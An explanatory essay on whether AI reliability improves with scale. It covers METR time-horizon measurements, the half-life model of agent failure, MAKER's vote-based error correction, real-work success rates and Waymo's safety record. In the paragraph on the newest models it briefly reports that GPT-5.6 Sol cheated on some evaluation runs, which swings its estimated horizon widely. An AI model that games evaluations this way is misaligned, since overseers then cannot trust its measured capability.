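Suppose a developer switches from an old algorithm and a small compute budget to a new algorithm and a large budget, and capability rises a hundredfold. If the developer changes the algorithm first, capability stays the same until the budget grows, so compute seems to account for the whole gain. If the budget grows first, capability rises tenfold, and the new algorithm then raises it another tenfold, so the two seem to contribute equally. Neither order gives a more correct answer, so the percentage in a claim such as "60% of the gain came from scale" may have no single correct value.

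Robustness can also depend on how scale and method combine. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given resistance to attack, and one way of training robot simulators on longer predictions helped only with a large compute budget. In such cases, reporting results for the old and new methods at both small and large model sizes is more informative than dividing the improvement between scale and method.

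Small experiments can also miss methods of this kind. In the table, a researcher with a compute budget of 10 would see no benefit from the new algorithm and might abandon it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore warns that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. The causation may also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were already scaling up.

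### More reliable systems from the same model

Software can reduce failures without any change to the model. Retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, supplies facts the model never learned and some of the context it would otherwise lack. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. Retrieval also makes products harder to compare, because a small model with a good search engine can answer questions that would otherwise need a much larger model.

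Verification checks each answer and asks for another if the check fails. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)w}$$

The reliability of checked answers depends heavily on how many wrong ones the checker accepts. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, nearly 99% of accepted answers are right. If it accepts 40% of the wrong ones, about 90% are right. Software tests and calculators can be good checkers, but a second copy of the same model may accept the errors it would have made itself.

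*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the most striking result for a fixed model, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call. This prevents earlier mistakes from accumulating in a long transcript, but it also creates more than a million places where the task can fail.

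MAKER therefore has the model vote on every move. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of the others by a set number of votes, $k$. If each vote is independent and right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case, the right move wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

The table applies this formula to a million steps and a hypothetical model that is right 99% of the time on each vote.

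| Lead required | Average votes per step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Voting takes four times as many calls, but it turns certain failure into almost certain success. Without voting, a model would need an error rate of one in 100 million steps to have the same chance. Even with voting, the system makes about four million calls to solve a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve almost instantly. A better model would need fewer calls, since one that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of only three votes to finish with 99.9% probability. Scale and software can therefore partly replace each other, and the reliability of the finished system doesn't show how much each contributed.

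The conditions were favourable because the prompt gave the model the rule for choosing each move, so it never had to plan. Each step also had one short right answer, which makes votes easy to count. A system can't simply count votes on replies to a customer's complaint, because two good replies will rarely match word for word.

Voting also fails when errors are not independent. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by four votes gives the right answer only about 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. MAKER tries to avoid such errors by discarding outputs whose structure suggests an error, but this can't catch a well-formed answer based on a shared misconception.

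*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of how decomposition and cross-checking keep errors from spreading, and cites MAKER as an example. The theory assumes that a check gives either a sound result or none. It doesn't cover systems in which models debate, because their arguments can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

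## Forecasting reliability from scaling trends

To predict when agents will be dependable enough to work unsupervised, forecasters need a measure that stays comparable over years of releases. Most use the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success. If reliability were catching up with capability, the gap between the two horizons would be closing.

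### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes people a time $t$, the fitted chance of success is

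$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon is $h$, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% requires $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is calculated from the same curve rather than measured separately.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from the data file behind METR's page, as it stood in October 2026.

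| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The ratio of 10 between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. Even without that result, the gap between the two horizons shows no sign of closing. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly equal doubling times of 204 and 207 days. Newer models are far more reliable than older ones on tasks of any given length,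 but only by about as much as their longer 50% horizons would predict.

Time horizons are harder to estimate for the newest models. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

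In November 2026, METR published results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which affects the horizons more than the trend. In the older data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

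### The half-life model

A success rate of 80% is too low for most unsupervised work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extrapolate to higher ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. If $\lambda$ is that failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If $T$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, $\lambda = \ln 2/T$, and

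$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is the per-step formula for compounding errors, with minutes instead of tokens. $T$ is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t_p = T\,\log_2(1/p)$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 $T$, and the 99% horizon is about $T/69$. The 50% horizon therefore has to double $\log_2 69 \approx 6.1$ times before an agent that now completes half of the tasks of a given length completes 99% of them. The table converts such doublings into months at three doubling times: Ord's figure of seven months, METR's estimate of 129 days for the period since 2023, and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

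| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings after 50% | At 7 months | At 129 days | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 $T$ | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 $T$ | 2.7 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 99% | $T$/69 | 6.1 | 43 | 26 | 22 |
| 99.9% | $T$/693 | 9.4 | 66 | 40 | 34 |

Beyond 99%, every further "nine" divides the failure rate by ten and takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at METR's 129-day rate.

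In this model, reliability does not need a separate forecast because the same number, $T$, determines success at every length. The model is therefore a precise version of the view that robustness improves only as fast as capability.

Successive releases differ in more than size, so the doublings also don't measure scale. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this acceleration may be a one-time effect of developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed its task suite.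 That change alone shortens the forecast wait for 99% reliability by about seven months.

### Testing the constant failure rate

Under the half-life model, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the ratio was about four, which he considered within the margin of error. All six models in the 2026 table have higher ratios.

A more flexible formula lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

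$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ is a time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and declines if $\kappa$ is smaller. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which Hamilton found $\kappa$ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord revised his view in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates decline during a task.

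Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, but the average success rate falls to 80% for 40-minute tasks and to 50% for tasks of about three hours, a ratio of 4.5 between the two lengths. Zhao proves that any METR curve with a ratio above four is compatible with failure rates that stay constant, fall or rise within each task.

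Repeated runs confirm that a model's reliability varies greatly among tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the half-life model applied equally to every task, six runs would all have the same outcome on at most about 7% of these tasks.

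Repeated runs also suggest that the failure rate may rise as a task goes on. If the rate were constant, requiring four successes in a row would shorten the 50% horizon fourfold, because four runs of a task would be as risky as one run of a task four times as long. A rising rate would shorten it by less. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

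This conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models on tasks where every step could be checked. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. A 16-hour task may therefore be harder from the start than two eight-hour tasks in a row.

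A constant failure rate fits more uniform tasks better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of generated tasks and found that geometric decay, the step-by-step version of Ord's model, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at 99% reliability. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 15 minutes, while METR's fitted curve gives about three and a half minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives 10 minutes and METR's curve gives 19 seconds. With METR's curve for Mythos, 99% reliability would arrive 8.2 doublings (35 months) after 50% reliability, compared with 6.1 doublings (26 months) under the half-life model.

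METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for such short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. For an agent with a horizon of many hours, the half-life model would predict a fifteenfold rise in failure rate over the same range.

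For someone delegating work, how reliability varies across tasks may matter more than the average. An agent with a two-hour horizon might already be dependable on a third of two-hour tasks, so a company that can identify those tasks could delegate them now instead of waiting six doublings. The agent may take longer than the formula predicts to become dependable on the rest.

### From test tasks to real work

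METR's older tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rare measurement from real work. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Under the half-life model, this implies that the horizon grew about 1.9-fold in seven months, doubling around every seven and a half months. That is roughly half as fast as the recent trend on METR's tasks. The true rate may be faster, because researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve.

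Results also varied by type of task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's estimates for real work as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from general capability scores. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, which would sharply lower the 80% horizon because an agent can't succeed on 80% of its tasks if more than a fifth have no solution.

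If both horizons grew at the same rate, even a large gap would mean only a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon on real work would lag the horizon on tests by 21 months. But Naam finds that the gap has been widening. If so, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

### The driving record

Machines have worked unsupervised for longer in driving, where failures have more serious consequences. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the driverless taxi company Waymo, studies how model size affects autoregressive transformers trained to predict the movements of nearby road users and to plan the car's own path.

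An open-loop test compares a driving model's planned path with what a driver did in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulation, so a small steering error changes the situation it faces next. Waymo found that closed-loop results also improved with scale. This is direct evidence that larger models can perform better when their earlier decisions affect the situations they face later, but it doesn't show whether errors grew more slowly or were smaller to begin with.

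Unlike with language models, the best way to scale was to grow parameters 1.5 times as fast as data, so ten times the compute would mean about four times the parameters and 2.5 times the data. Extra inference compute could partly replace size. Waymo generated many possible paths with a smaller model and grouped similar ones, and the results were competitive with a larger model's up to a point, after which the larger model was more efficient.

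Waymo's average safety on public roads is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. That mileage is enough to measure injuries, but it is less useful for measuring deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the same distance.

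The same month, several Waymo cars entered a freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

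Both records can be accurate, because closures make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose a car makes one serious error per million miles on ordinary roads, meets ten closures in that distance and mishandles one of them. Half its serious errors come from those ten brief encounters. Making it ten times safer on ordinary roads would reduce its total serious errors only from 2 to 1.1 per million miles. Cars in a fleet also share software, so they can repeat the same mistake, whereas a closure that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next.

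This evidence does not isolate the effect of scale. Waymo's safety also depends on sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and where the cars drive. Withdrawing from freeways, for example, may improve the crash record without any change to the model. The scaling study varied model size under controlled conditions, but it measured performance in simulation. The crash statistics come from real roads and don't compare models of different sizes. Waymo would have to run models of different sizes in otherwise identical cars and compare how they handle rare situations such as closures to connect the two.

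### What forecasters expect

Some forecasters expect reliability to improve along with everything else, much as *The Scaling Hypothesis* predicted in 2020. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calls METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast looked much too conservative.

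Automated research could bring the dates closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If the doubling time fell from 129 days to half that, agents would reach 99% reliability 13 months after reaching 50%, instead of 26. However, the estimate concerns capability, not reliability. This position would be weaker if the 50% horizon kept doubling while the 80% horizon stalled, or if faster research did not make agents fail less often at a given job.

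Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, expects slower progress. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla gained perhaps two or three nines in his five years there. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. The half-life model also implies a constant interval between nines, which is 23 months at the old doubling time of seven months. Karpathy and the trend forecasters can therefore agree about the shape of the curve but disagree about how much faster the work now goes. It would count against Karpathy's view if a single release cut failures at an established job from one in 100 to one in 10,000 without special work on that job, or if each successive nine took much longer than the last.

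Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They also expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. Results from METR's new tasks give their view some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

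Models are also improving at open-ended work. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If success on open-ended tasks began to rise as fast as success on checkable ones, the gap between them would stop growing. The claim about organisations needs a different test. It would be weakened if companies handed over whole jobs soon after agents became reliable at them, with little change to how the companies work.
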